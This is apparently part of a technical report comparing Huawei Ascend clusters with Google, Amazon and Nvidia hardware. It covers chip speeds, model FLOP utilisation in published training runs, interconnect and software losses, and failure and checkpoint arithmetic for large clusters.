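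Google has also trained on much smaller pods. *Gemma* (2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,096 v5e chips in 16 pods. Within each pod, each copy of the model was split across 16 chips, and the pods exchanged gradients over the ordinary data-centre network. The whole cluster's rated speed equalled that of about 815 H100s. A model that small doesn't need large tensor- or expert-parallel groups, so the run shows only that data parallelism works well across many pods of slow chips.

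To estimate how much the large pods contribute, Jouppi and colleagues also simulated TPU v4 chips in groups of eight joined by InfiniBand, a standard cluster network. Summing gradients took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, but they judged that training as a whole might slow by as little as 10 per cent. In Huawei's simulation of a similar change, supernodes raised MFU by a factor of 2.75. The two estimates concern different chips, models and cluster sizes, and each comes from a company that favours its own network. Large mixtures of experts probably gain more from a big domain than the models Google considered in 2023. Still, the difference is a reason not to apply Huawei's factor to training in general.

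### Trainium and Project Rainier

Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak of 0.667 PFLOP/s in 16-bit formats (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, *Amazon’s AI Resurgence*, 2025). Matching one Blackwell GPU would take 3.75 of these chips, slightly more than the 3.2 Ascend 910Cs needed. Its successor, Trainium3, has 2.52 PFLOP/s in FP8 (AWS, *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training*, 2025), and Amazon sells up to 144 of them as one UltraServer with 362 PFLOP/s (Amazon, 2025). According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator, competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*, the chip is roughly half as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, but the UltraServer is slightly faster than Nvidia's rack of 72. Like Huawei, Amazon therefore makes up for slower chips by using more of them, about two for each of Nvidia's.

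Project Rainier is the largest Trainium2 cluster. Amazon says it has nearly 500,000 chips, which would give it a peak of about 330 EFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, equal to that of about 133,000 Blackwell GPUs. Fast links join only 64 chips at a time, in scale-up domains called UltraServers, and a slower network connects the UltraServers within and between data centres.

Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reports that Rainier covers sites in three states, needs about a gigawatt of power and could reach 1,300 EFLOP/s. He also puts its size at a million chips, but Amazon uses that number for all the Trainium2 chips running Claude. A million of these chips would reach 1,300 EFLOP/s at twice their 16-bit speed, so the reported speed is probably an 8-bit rating for all the chips running Claude rather than Rainier's alone.

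The companies mostly describe training and inference (running finished models) together. Amazon writes that Anthropic uses Rainier to "build and deploy" Claude. Anthropic (2026) says it uses more than a million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude" and calls Amazon its primary training provider. Neither company says which models Anthropic pretrained on these chips or reports an MFU.

Outside reports suggest that pretraining is a minor use. Albergotti writes that most of the chips ran inference in October 2025, while some did training runs in the evening and paused them during the day. A run that stops for half of each day takes twice as long on the same chips, so this schedule probably suits experiments better than a large pretraining run. A month earlier, Ontiveros and colleagues had expected Amazon's new campuses to serve only Anthropic's training. By October 2026, *Amazon’s Trainium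 Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) listed Anthropic's uses as inference and generating attempts for reinforcement learning, both of which need little communication between groups of chips.

Anthropic also built Claude using more than one kind of chip. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that took years to build and assigns Anthropic's workloads to Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Amazon's case is therefore much weaker evidence about pretraining than Google's, although it shows that slower chips can handle a large share of a frontier laboratory's other work.

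### Which of their advantages does Huawei lack?

Raw chip speed is not one of them, at least against the chips in these clusters:

| | TPU v5p | Trainium2 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak | 0.46 PFLOP/s | 0.67 PFLOP/s | 0.78 PFLOP/s |
| HBM | 96 GB | 96 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.8 TB/s | 2.9 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth, one way | 600 GB/s | not compared | 390 GB/s |
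| Chips in the scale-up domain | 8,960 | 64 | 384 |

The Ascend 910C has 1.7 times the rated speed of the TPU v5p, the 0.46 PFLOP/s chip that Google used to train Gemini 2.5. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* assumes a lower rating for the 910C, 0.6 PFLOP/s, which is still above the v5p's but below Trainium2's. The v5p has more link bandwidth, both in total and relative to its arithmetic speed, and ratings don't show how much of its speed each chip reaches in training. But if a chip as slow as the v5p can train a frontier model, the 910C's specifications alone can't rule it out.

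Huawei's main disadvantage is in manufacturing. Google made the TPU v4 with the same 7-nanometre technology that Nvidia used for the A100. The A100's die was about 40 per cent larger, but its peak speed was only 13 per cent higher, so the TPU did about 23 per cent more arithmetic per square millimetre. Google could therefore use more of these slower chips without using more silicon, and on the benchmarks they used less power. Huawei's chips are slow because they are made with an older process, so replacing Nvidia's chips with them takes more silicon and more power.

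Amazon seems to accept a power penalty similar to Huawei's. If Rainier's gigawatt covers a million Trainium2 chips, each uses about 1 kW, or 1.5 W per TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, against 1.86 W for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and 0.81 W for Nvidia's Blackwell rack. This estimate is rough because the gigawatt is a round number and the chip count is uncertain. Export restrictions limit Huawei's supply of both silicon and memory, but Amazon can order more chips whenever it finds the power, and its Trainium3 uses a 3-nanometre process. Google and Amazon also buy current HBM, with 192 GB on each Ironwood chip and 144 GB on each Trainium3, compared with 96 GB on Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

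The software difference is less clear-cut. Google has used its XLA compiler, which turns a model's code into instructions for the chip, for every training TPU since 2017. Jouppi and colleagues add that the chip's basic design has stayed the same, so Google can reuse earlier optimisations and have tuned models ready when a new TPU arrives. Amazon had no such head start, and when Chen and Patel tested Trainium3's software in October 2026, they found it improving quickly but still far less mature than CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

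According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic got around this by writing its own kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chip. Semafor reported that Amazon also opened Trainium2's instruction set to Anthropic, and Amazon says the two engineering teams talk almost daily. A mature compiler is therefore helpful but not essential for a laboratory with strong engineers and the chipmaker's cooperation. Huawei designs its own chips, network and software, and trains its own Pangu models on them, so it can design them to work together, as Google can. Other Chinese laboratories are closer to Anthropic's position and would need similar help from Huawei.

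Huawei's customers also have less choice. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says Trainium offers high performance at much lower cost, but the saving depends on the workload. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's chips were cheaper than Trainium2 per unit of effective training compute. Trainium2 was competitive on cost per unit of memory bandwidth, which matters more for reinforcement learning. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 beats Nvidia's GB300 on performance per dollar in inference.

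Anthropic can give each type of chip the work it does best. A Chinese laboratory without access to Nvidia's chips has to use Ascends for everything, including the many small experiments with new model designs. Chen and Patel write that Trainium had handled such experiments worse than any other work, because experiments need a much wider range of software functions than inference does.

The American companies have also been catching up with Nvidia. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Google's Ironwood at 2.3 PFLOP/s in BF16, 92 per cent of a Blackwell GPU's speed. According to ServeTheHome, Google's next training chip, the TPU 8t, comes in pods of 9,600 chips with a total of 121 EFLOP/s in FP4, or 12.6 PFLOP/s per chip. Google has fallen behind again, since Nvidia's Rubin reaches 17.5 PFLOP/s even in the higher-precision FP8 format. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4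 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to release Trainium4 in the second half of 2027 with ten times Trainium3's computing performance.

Huawei's gap has widened instead, and it takes 19 Ascend 950DTs to match one Rubin GPU in FP8. Among the chips that trained Gemini, the v5e had the largest gap, which was fivefold. Google's success with the v5p is therefore a good precedent for training on the 910C, but neither Google nor Amazon has shown that a lab can keep up with rivals whose chips are 19 times as fast.

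## How much of the rated compute is used during training?

All the ratios so far compare rated speeds, but no chip trains a model at its full rating. The best-documented large run on Ascend chips produced Pangu Ultra MoE, a Huawei model with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for any one token. On about 6,000 chips, Huawei's engineers reached an MFU of 30.0 per cent, after starting from 18.9 per cent on about 4,000. *Pangu Ultra MoE* lists four changes behind the improvement, and its cumulative percentages imply these steps:

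| Change | MFU afterwards | Gain over the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% | |
| Recompute fewer intermediate results | 21.9% | 16% |
| Overlap communication with calculation | 24.3% | 11% |
| Reduce waiting for the host | 28.2% | 16% |
| Merge small operations into larger ones | 30.0% | 6% |

Only the second change concerns the links between chips. Before the first change, the chips recomputed whole layers to save memory. The engineers reduced this calculation by recomputing only a few operations that free a lot of memory for little extra work, and by moving some other results to the CPUs' memory.

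The third change was to the host, the CPU side of each server, which sends the accelerators their operations one after another. If a host falls behind, its accelerators wait, and so do all the chips that need their results. The engineers removed points where the host had to wait for an accelerator's answer before issuing the next operation, and tied training processes to particular CPU cores. This added 3.9 percentage points of MFU, compared with 2.4 from the better overlap of communication.

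The engineers planned the run for the older Ascend 910B and for slow links between servers, so it does not test UnifiedBus.

### Comparison with Nvidia clusters

Published MFU figures differ in which operations they include. The Pangu cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. Each chip therefore did about 57 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, by the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), on a smaller Huawei model, rates the accelerators in Huawei's Ascend 800T A2 servers at 256 TFLOP/s in FP16, a 16-bit format. If the larger model was trained on the same accelerators, its MFU by this rule was 22 per cent. The gap between that and the published 30 per cent probably comes from attention, which the rule leaves out. Epoch AI's comparison of the 910B with the H100 implies a higher rating of about 330 TFLOP/s, which would lower the 22 per cent to 17.

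*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies almost the same rule to a model trained on Nvidia's B300 and reports 21 per cent of the BF16 peak. Slow steps after restarts reduce the average to 18 per cent. Counted in this similar way, the two runs used roughly the same share of their rated compute.

Two later reports give figures for the Ascend 910C. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei and Zhejiang University, reports an MFU of 19.1 per cent when training a mixture-of-experts model with 505 billion parameters on 384 packages. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on CloudMatrix 384, where the MFU rose from 11.67 to 34.22 per cent. This kind of post-training uses the same forward and backward passes as pretraining.

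For Nvidia, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports the speed of a well-tuned training library on DeepSeek-V3. The H100 run used FP8, and the GB200 and GB300 runs almost certainly did too, so their fair MFU is the one in the last column:

| Model and chip | Useful speed per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, Ascend 910B | 77 TFLOP/s | 30% | no native FP8 |
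| 505-billion-parameter model, Ascend 910C | 135 TFLOP/s | 19% | no native FP8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Ascend 910C | about 240 TFLOP/s | 34% | no native FP8 |
| Beam, B300 | 473 TFLOP/s | 21% | not compared |
| DeepSeek-V3, H100 | 368 TFLOP/s | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | 1,048 TFLOP/s | 42% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | 1,233 TFLOP/s | 49% | 25% |

Ascend clusters use at least as large a share of their rated compute as Nvidia clusters when each run is measured against the rating for the number format it used. But the GB200 did 4 to 8 times as much useful arithmetic as a 910C package, although its BF16 rating is only 3.2 times as high. Much of that difference comes from FP8, which doubles the GB200's rating and raises its real speed even when the chip uses a smaller share of that rating.

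The speeds for the 910C are less certain than they appear in the table. Sun and colleagues' logs imply a peak of about 353 TFLOP/s per die, or 706 TFLOP/s per package, and the table assumes the same peak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Xu's figure for the supernode implies 780 TFLOP/s per package, which would lower the 19.1 per cent figure to 17.3 per cent.

Nvidia's hardware does not guarantee a high MFU either. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish legal language models, reports median MFUs of 19 to 21 per cent, measured against the BF16 peak, for two small dense models trained on H100s.

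### An account of one training step

Sun and colleagues also break down the step time of the 505-billion-parameter model. Calculation took 65.1 per cent of it, communication that the chips could not hide behind calculation took 31.4 per cent, and the chips were idle for 3.5 per cent. The run recomputed 47 of the model's 51 layers, which adds about 31 per cent to the required arithmetic. Together these figures give an approximate account of where the peak compute went:

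| Use of the peak | Share |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic that the model requires (the MFU) | 19% |
| Recomputation | 6% |
| Waiting for communication | 31% |
| Idle | 4% |
| Calculating below peak speed | 40% |

The first two rows add up to the hardware FLOP utilisation, which *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* distinguishes from MFU. The largest loss occurred while the chips were calculating, not while they were waiting for each other.

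### Visible and hidden communication

The run used as many packages as one CloudMatrix 384 holds, so its traffic probably stayed on UnifiedBus. Sending tokens to their experts and back still took 19.5 per cent of the step time. Optimiser communication took 7.8 per cent, and collecting and summing the sharded weights and gradients took 2.9 per cent.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has quite a different profile. With the initial layout, communication made up 52.2 per cent of the time that the chips spent on all operations. Tensor and data parallelism accounted for almost half of that communication time, pipeline parallelism for 37 per cent and expert parallelism for only 14.5 per cent. *SLAI T-Rex* attributes the small expert share to the fast interconnect, and much of the pipeline share to chips waiting for an earlier stage to finish, a wait that a faster link would not shorten. To cut the tensor-parallel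 traffic, the revised layout split the attention layers across two chips instead of four and kept each expert whole.

Communication also slows calculation that runs at the same time. Running the links near full speed occupies half of a die's vector cores, which the model's calculations also use, and copying data in and out of communication buffers takes up memory bandwidth. When Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on 512 dies, communication through Huawei's standard library slowed simultaneous calculation by 25 per cent. A version that reads and writes the program's data directly reduced the slowdown to 13 per cent.

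Overlapping calculation and communication still shortened the step by 26 per cent with the standard library and by 31 per cent with direct copies, compared with doing them in turn. The full StrataCL library made steps up to 1.4 times as fast on the same chips and links, reducing their time by up to 29 per cent. Some of the apparent limits of the interconnect are therefore due to the software that drives it.

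### Hybrid sharding

China Telecom's engineers trained their Xing 4 model with hybrid sharding, because sharding the weights over the whole cluster would have sent frequent exchanges across the slow network between supernodes. With hybrid sharding, each supernode holds at least one complete copy of the model, so these exchanges stay within it and only summed gradients travel between supernodes.

The order of the work also affects how much of the rated compute is used. In the backward pass, a chip calculates one layer's gradients while it collects the next layer's weights and passes on the previous layer's gradients. The exchange between supernodes runs in the background, and the chips wait for it only at the end of the pass.

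In the test on 1,024 chips, this layout cut the step time from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. Keeping the pipeline but giving each chip two separate groups of layers had cut it only to 34.2 seconds. *TeleChat to Xing4* then reports further gains from removing unnecessary calculation. The model's optimiser, Muon, has to process each weight matrix as a whole, so every chip with a slice of a matrix had been rebuilding the full matrix and repeating the same work. Assigning each matrix to a single chip cut the step to 28.9 seconds, and recomputing fewer operations then cut it to 26.9 seconds. In a separate test that also started from 28.9 seconds, handling the gradients of the attention index layer by layer cut the step to 24.5 seconds.

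The usual rule does not give a fair MFU from these times because it counts almost none of the work done by sparse attention and the index that selects tokens for it. In this test, which used texts of 262,144 tokens, that work took 64 per cent of the calculation time in the forward pass of one layer.

### Losses that grow with the cluster

The Xing 4 engineers also gave different kinds of training threads their own cores on the host CPUs and moved logging, monitoring and other background services elsewhere. Throughput rose by 1–2 per cent on 512 accelerators and by 5–10 per cent on 8,192.

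The same fix gained more on the larger cluster because one late server can delay all the others. With eight packages per server, the two clusters have 64 and 1,024 servers. If each server has a 0.3 per cent chance of a delay in any given step, at least one is late in 17 per cent of steps on the small cluster and 95 per cent on the large one. In this example the loss grows about fivefold, roughly as the measured gain did, while the cluster grows sixteenfold. The loss grows more slowly than the cluster because two servers that are late in the same step cause only one wait.

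An MFU measured on a few hundred chips therefore likely overstates the MFU of a cluster of many thousands. The gap is worse with slower chips because they need more servers to reach the same total speed. CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 rack both have one CPU for every two accelerators, so for the same BF16 rating, Huawei's system has 3.2 times as many CPUs that can fall behind.

Dividing the work more finely also gives each chip smaller pieces, and every piece adds a fixed overhead. Sun and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 16 Ascend devices, once with two sequences of text in each microbatch and once with one. The total batch was the same, but with the smaller microbatches the chips started almost twice as many operations and exchanges, and each training step took 9.8 seconds instead of 6.1.

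### Matrix units, vector units and memory

Each die of the 910C has 24 AI cores, each with one matrix core and two vector cores. The matrix cores multiply 16 × 16 blocks of numbers and provide nearly all of the rated speed. The vector cores handle the remaining work, such as additions, normalisation and conversions between number formats.

These two kinds of work need very different amounts of memory bandwidth. Multiplying two matrices of n × n numbers takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² inputs, so the chip uses each number many times. Adding two lists of BF16 numbers moves 6 bytes for every operation. A die's memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s therefore limits addition to 0.27 TFLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the matrix peak. Faster vector cores would not help unless memory also became faster. Designers put most of the arithmetic into matrix units because most of a model's FLOP are matrix products.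 Increasing memory bandwidth takes more or faster HBM, which Huawei has trouble obtaining.

The profile of DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how much time this imbalance can waste. Matrix products accounted for only a third of the calculation time. Operations on the vector cores took 36.5 per cent, during which the units that load data were busy 68 per cent of the time and the arithmetic units about 15 per cent. The slowest operation was the backward pass of sparse attention, which has to gather scattered pieces of data. Format conversion ran 40,063 times in one step. If communication took half of the total time, as in the initial layout, matrix products took only about 16 per cent of the total, which fits the initial MFU of 11.67 per cent.

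China Telecom's engineers likewise describe the 910C as strong in matrix arithmetic but more constrained, by comparison, in vector arithmetic and memory bandwidth. On paper, though, the 910C has more memory bandwidth relative to its BF16 speed than a Blackwell GPU does. It must do about 244 BF16 operations for each byte it reads from memory to stay fully busy, while a Blackwell GPU must do about 312. Bandwidth alone therefore would not explain a lower MFU in BF16 training.

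### Models designed around the chip

A laboratory can reduce these losses when it designs the model. Fewer, wider layers reduce the number of exchanges between chips and the work of normalisation and routing. China Telecom compared two versions of Xing 4 with the same total number of expert weights. One has 60 layers with experts 1,536 values wide, and the other has 45 layers with experts 2,048 values wide. The wider version trained about 10 per cent faster. It also sends each token to eight experts instead of six.

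Huawei's engineers chose the shape of Pangu Ultra MoE by simulating about 10,000 designs. The chosen design has 61 layers and a hidden width of 7,680. In the simulation it trained nearly 15 per cent faster than an otherwise identical model with 66 layers, although it has only 8 per cent fewer layers. The rest of the speedup is probably due to how the layers fit the pipeline, which has 16 stages with two groups of layers each. At two layers per group, the pipeline holds 64 layers. That is enough for the 61 layers and some additional prediction work, but not for 66 layers. The engineers also made the matrix dimensions multiples of 256, so that they still divide into 16 × 16 blocks after the model is split across chips.

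Training also loses compute when some experts are overloaded. To avoid this, the smaller Pangu Pro MoE divides its 64 experts into eight groups and sends every token to exactly one expert in each group, so chips that hold different groups receive equal numbers of tokens. According to *Pangu Pro MoE*, this cut the imbalance between chips by more than half. Separately, the team raised the model's MFU by a relative 35 per cent with a new parallel layout, more efficient exchanges between experts, better overlap and merged operations.

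Grouping the experts prevents a token from going to two experts in the same group, even though they might suit it best. For the larger model, the engineers let tokens go to any expert and instead moved busy experts between chips during training, which improved MFU by a relative 10 per cent. They rejected the simpler fix of skipping tokens when an expert is full, because tests showed it would have dropped about 8 per cent of tokens in the 718-billion-parameter model and it led to a worse loss in a smaller model.

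### How mature is the software?

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, includes the runtime, a library of operations, a compiler and HCCL, the library for collective operations. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework, and an adapter called torch_npu translates PyTorch's operations into CANN's. Huawei also has its own framework, MindSpore, which China Telecom used for Xing 4.

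*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports that running two models on 16 Ascend devices took twelve patches to Huawei's adapter for vLLM, a popular inference program. Yu also had to switch off several features that would have made the models faster, and restart the service when devices failed under load. One error corrupted the output without any warning, but only when the model ran in more than one pipeline stage. Yu was running inference on a single server with an unusually complex new model, so these problems are weak evidence of how often training fails. But Yu attributes them to Huawei having tested fewer combinations of features than Nvidia's users take for granted, and that cause probably applies more widely.

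Teams training models on Ascend work on similar problems. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), which covers an earlier China Telecom model family, lists systematic checks of numerical accuracy among the main parts of the training system, along with work on delays caused by hosts and devices.

Software written for other networks can also run slowly on Huawei's. PyTorch's standard tool for sharded training packs many weights into one large buffer before sending them, which saves time on a network where each message has a high overhead. On 16 Ascend dies, Sun and colleagues found that this packing and unpacking took 0.45 seconds of a 3.7-second step. Most of the buffers were also sizes that the links carried at half the normal bandwidth. Their replacement, which sends each weight matrix directly, cut the step time by 30 per cent.

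In a larger test on 64 packages, with a 7-billion-parameter model without experts, the new software reached an MFU of 48.02 per cent, compared with 35.65 per cent for Megatron, a widely used training library. The comparison is imperfect because most of the researchers work at Huawei, they ran each system only once, and the settings differed slightly. But the losses of the two versions stayed almost identical over 1,000 steps, so the higher speed did not come from doing less training.

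Huawei is addressing the software gap by publishing tools like this one, which is open source and has versions of its main components for both PyTorch and MindSpore. The Shenzhen team instead automated part of the work with an AI agent that rewrites slow operations for the Ascend chip, tests them on the hardware and keeps the faster versions. This was one of several changes that together almost tripled the MFU of DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the 11.67 per cent that the open-source recipe delivered. A laboratory without such specialists would have stayed at that initial level.

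### What a faster interconnect could recover

If communication in the 505-billion-parameter run had taken no time, MFU would have risen from 19.1 to 27.8 per cent, a factor of 1.46. Faster links could not have directly achieved more than this, and the Shenzhen team gained more by changing its layout and software on existing hardware.

The limit is tighter for Pangu Ultra MoE. Its engineers report that they overlapped 95 per cent of the communication they targeted with computation, and that the pipeline left chips idle 10.5 per cent of the time. A large scale-up domain could make the pipeline unnecessary, but removing all this idle time would raise MFU only from 30 to about 33.5 per cent.

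Large domains can also help indirectly. Spreading the weights and optimiser state over more chips leaves each chip more memory for intermediate results, so it recomputes fewer of them. But a faster link does not reduce delays caused by a late host, an overloaded expert or a matrix unit waiting for data from its chip's own memory.

None of these measurements directly tests Huawei's simulated 2.75-fold gain from supernodes. A direct test would run the same model on the same chips, once in a supernode and once in ordinary eight-chip servers, with equally well-tuned software for both.

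## What happens to reliability when a run needs more chips?

A synchronous training run stops when any one of its chips stops. If a chip fails, the others reach the next collective operation and wait for its data until a time limit expires and the software ends the job. The operator then has to find the faulty part, replace it or route around it, and restart every chip from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimiser state. The run loses all the work done since that checkpoint. A broken link has the same effect if the data cannot take another route.

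Failures become more frequent as a run uses more chips. If one part fails every T hours on average, n such parts produce n/T failures an hour, so the whole machine's mean time between failures is T/n hours.

Meta's Llama 3 run, the usual baseline, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. This averages one interruption per 5.8 years of operation for each GPU, including interruptions caused by servers, the network and software. If slower chips are equally reliable, a cluster with 3.2 times as many of them stops every 58 minutes. To keep the interval at 3.1 hours, each slower chip would have to average 18.5 years of operation per interruption.

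Newer figures are less complete. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses 73 days of logs from a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 63 servers, and still cites the Llama 3 record as evidence that large runs fail every few hours. At Llama 3's rate, a 504-GPU cluster would stop only about every four days. The study also found that operators' removals of faulty servers were concentrated in part of the cluster. Because failures are not spread evenly, an operator who replaces the worst servers can have fewer failures than the simple formula predicts.

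*MCCL* (2026), a paper on a library for collective operations, repeats an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average. The arithmetic is right, since five years divided by 100,000 is 26 minutes. But the five-year lifetime is an assumption, and probably a pessimistic one, because with one such link per GPU, link failures alone would have interrupted Llama 3's training more often than all causes together did.

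### The cost of each failure

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a failure but takes more time. Suppose that saving takes d seconds, the run saves every s seconds, and failures come every M seconds on average. Saving takes up a share d/s of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so repeated work takes up a share s/(2M). The sum is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives

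best interval between checkpoints = √(2dM),

share of time lost = √(2d/M).

This is Young's formula, which John Young published in 1974. If saving takes 30 seconds, the Llama 3 cluster should save about every 14 minutes and would lose 7 per cent of its time. The cluster with 3.2 times as many chips should save every 8 minutes and would lose 13 per cent.

Restarting the job takes additional time. Liao and colleagues put the average repair time in Huawei's existing systems at 75 minutes. They say new monitoring tools can locate a network fault within 10 minutes and move the job to other hardware within another 3. The table uses this faster time of 13 minutes for all failures. Its last row uses the FP8 ratio of 19 Ascend 950DTs to one Rubin GPU.

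| Cluster | Time between failures | Checkpoints and repeated work, 30 s to save | Same, 3 s to save | Restarting, 13 min each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 fast chips | 3.1 hours | 7% | 2% | 7% |
| 52,400 slow chips | 58 minutes | 13% | 4% | 18% |
| 311,000 slow chips | 10 minutes | 32% | 10% | 57% |

Checkpoint losses grow only with the square root of the number of chips, but restart losses at first grow almost in proportion to it. Fast recovery therefore matters more than fast checkpointing in a very large cluster of slow chips. With the old 75-minute repair time, even the 52,400-chip cluster would spend more than half its time restarting.

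The first row is realistic for a well-run cluster. With quick checkpoints, its losses add up to about 9 per cent. Google reported that the chips training Gemini 2.5, in a cluster at least as large, spent 93.4 per cent of the time computing, and that about 4.5 per cent of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks. These losses total about 11 per cent.

Saving a checkpoint in a tenth of the time cuts the checkpoint loss by a factor of about three. A common way to save faster is to copy the data from the chips into the memory of their host CPUs, then write the copy to disk while training continues. If 3.2 times as many chips share the same model state, each has 3.2 times less to copy, and the shorter saving time exactly offsets the more frequent failures. This offset is lost if all the chips write directly to one shared storage system. A model with a trillion parameters has up to 16 TB of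 state, so saving it in 30 seconds would need about 530 GB/s of storage bandwidth however many chips there are.

Recovery also depends on the cluster software. *From Detection to Recovery* points out that ordinary cluster software is built for short programs that keep no state and can simply start again. The system in that study instead tracks each job's checkpoints so it can resume from the latest one.

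### Optical modules as a separate source of faults

Llama 3's failure rate may be too low for CloudMatrix 384, which has 6,912 optical modules, or 18 for each package. Liao and colleagues estimate how often the parts of a network for about 8,000 chips would fail in a year:

| Part | Clos network | UB-Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Optical links | 574 | 1.6 |
| Electrical cables | 14 | 6 |
| Small switches | 18 | 81 |
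| Large switches | 27 | 0.6 |
| Mean time between failures | 13.8 hours | 98.5 hours |

Optical links account for 91 per cent of the failures in the Clos network, the type CloudMatrix 384 uses. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 52,400 chips would have an optical fault every 2.4 hours. If each fault stopped the run, the interval between interruptions would fall from 58 to about 41 minutes. This calculation slightly overstates the problem, because Llama 3's record already includes faults in Meta's own network. The failure estimates for the Clos network come from the company that designed UB-Mesh, and Liao and colleagues do not say how many modules per chip that network has.

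Later designs have fewer optical parts that can fail. The Atlas 950 has about 4 optical modules per chip, while the Atlas 960E has 1.3 near-packaged units per chip, each larger than a module.

### Spare chips, spare light paths and retransmission

UB-Mesh includes a spare chip in each rack of 64 so that a run can keep its layout after a failure. Without the spare, a group of eight chips that lost one would have to continue with seven, and few matrices divide evenly into seven parts. At the rate Llama 3's training was interrupted, and assuming every interruption was a chip fault, a rack would need its spare about once a month. If replacing the broken chip took a day, there would be a 3 per cent chance of a second failure in the rack during that day. A chip failure still interrupts the run, which has to reload the data lost from the chip's memory, but the spare makes the interruption shorter.

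Redundant light paths can prevent the interruption. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* list "2+2 optical path protection" between cabinets, which presumably means two working paths and two in reserve. Suppose a module fails once in 200 years on average and takes a day to replace. The chance that a particular backup module fails during that day is about 1 in 73,000. Independent faults would then almost never cut a connection, although a damaged cable or a bad batch of modules could still disable both the working and backup paths. The switch to the backup also has to be fast, because a gap of more than 100 milliseconds can crash a chip that is waiting for a direct read.

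Retransmission corrects briefer errors. When a UnifiedBus link resends its own lost data (link-level retransmission), the run loses very little time. The Atlas 950 specifications instead list transport-layer retransmission, in which the original sender resends the data over the whole route. This takes longer but also recovers data lost inside a switch. The machine may well use both. According to the specifications, a link also keeps working at reduced speed when some of its lanes degrade.

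Huawei summarises such measures in a single number, availability:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + repair time).

Counting only network failures, Liao and colleagues calculate availability of 98.8 per cent for UB-Mesh and 91.6 per cent for the Clos network if repairs take 75 minutes. Cutting repairs to 13 minutes raises UB-Mesh to 99.78 per cent. By the same formula, it would raise the Clos network to 98.5 per cent, so quicker repairs would improve availability nearly as much as switching to UB-Mesh.

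Huawei claims 99.8 per cent availability for the Atlas 960E, a supernode of 4,096 chips that has not shipped yet, according to TechNode. At Llama 3's failure rate, 4,096 chips would be interrupted every 12 hours, and each recovery would have to take about 90 seconds to achieve that availability. Either Huawei expects its hardware to fail far less often than Meta's did, or the figure excludes faults that stop a training job but not the supernode. A run that needs many supernodes at once would also have lower availability than each supernode alone. If faults were independent, all 125 supernodes in a 512,000-chip run would be working simultaneously 78 per cent of the time.

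### Slow chips

Some faulty parts keep working, but more slowly. *MCCL* describes links and other components whose recovery mechanisms slow them down, for example by repeatedly correcting errors. Because every chip waits for the slowest one, a single chip that takes 10 per cent longer can slow the whole run by nearly as much. Over a day, the run would lose more than two hours of training this way, more than it would lose to most restarts.

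A larger cluster is also more likely to contain a degraded chip. If one chip in 10,000 were degraded at any time, a cluster of 16,384 chips would contain at least one 81 per cent of the time, and a cluster of 52,400 almost always would. The one-in-10,000 rate is only an illustration, because *MCCL* does not report a measured rate.

A slow chip is harder to find than a dead one because all the other chips slow down with it. To find it, the operator has to compare how long each chip calculates before it starts waiting. A degraded part can slow thousands of steps in a row, unlike the late hosts that China Telecom dealt with, which delay individual steps.

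### Silent errors

A chip can also return a wrong number without warning, for example because a bit has flipped in its memory or arithmetic units. Summing the gradients then spreads the error to every copy of the model. If such errors occur at a fixed rate per chip, a cluster with 3.2 times as many chips has 3.2 times as many errors. If they occur at a fixed rate per operation, the number of errors stays the same, since the run needs the same amount of arithmetic.

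Errors from faulty chips are hard to detect because correct results also vary slightly. In BF16, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because the format cannot represent 257. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore still gives 256, while adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Chips normally add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so two correct runs can differ. Deterministic operators fix the order, so the same inputs always give the same bits. An engineer can then repeat a calculation on another chip, and any difference reveals a fault.

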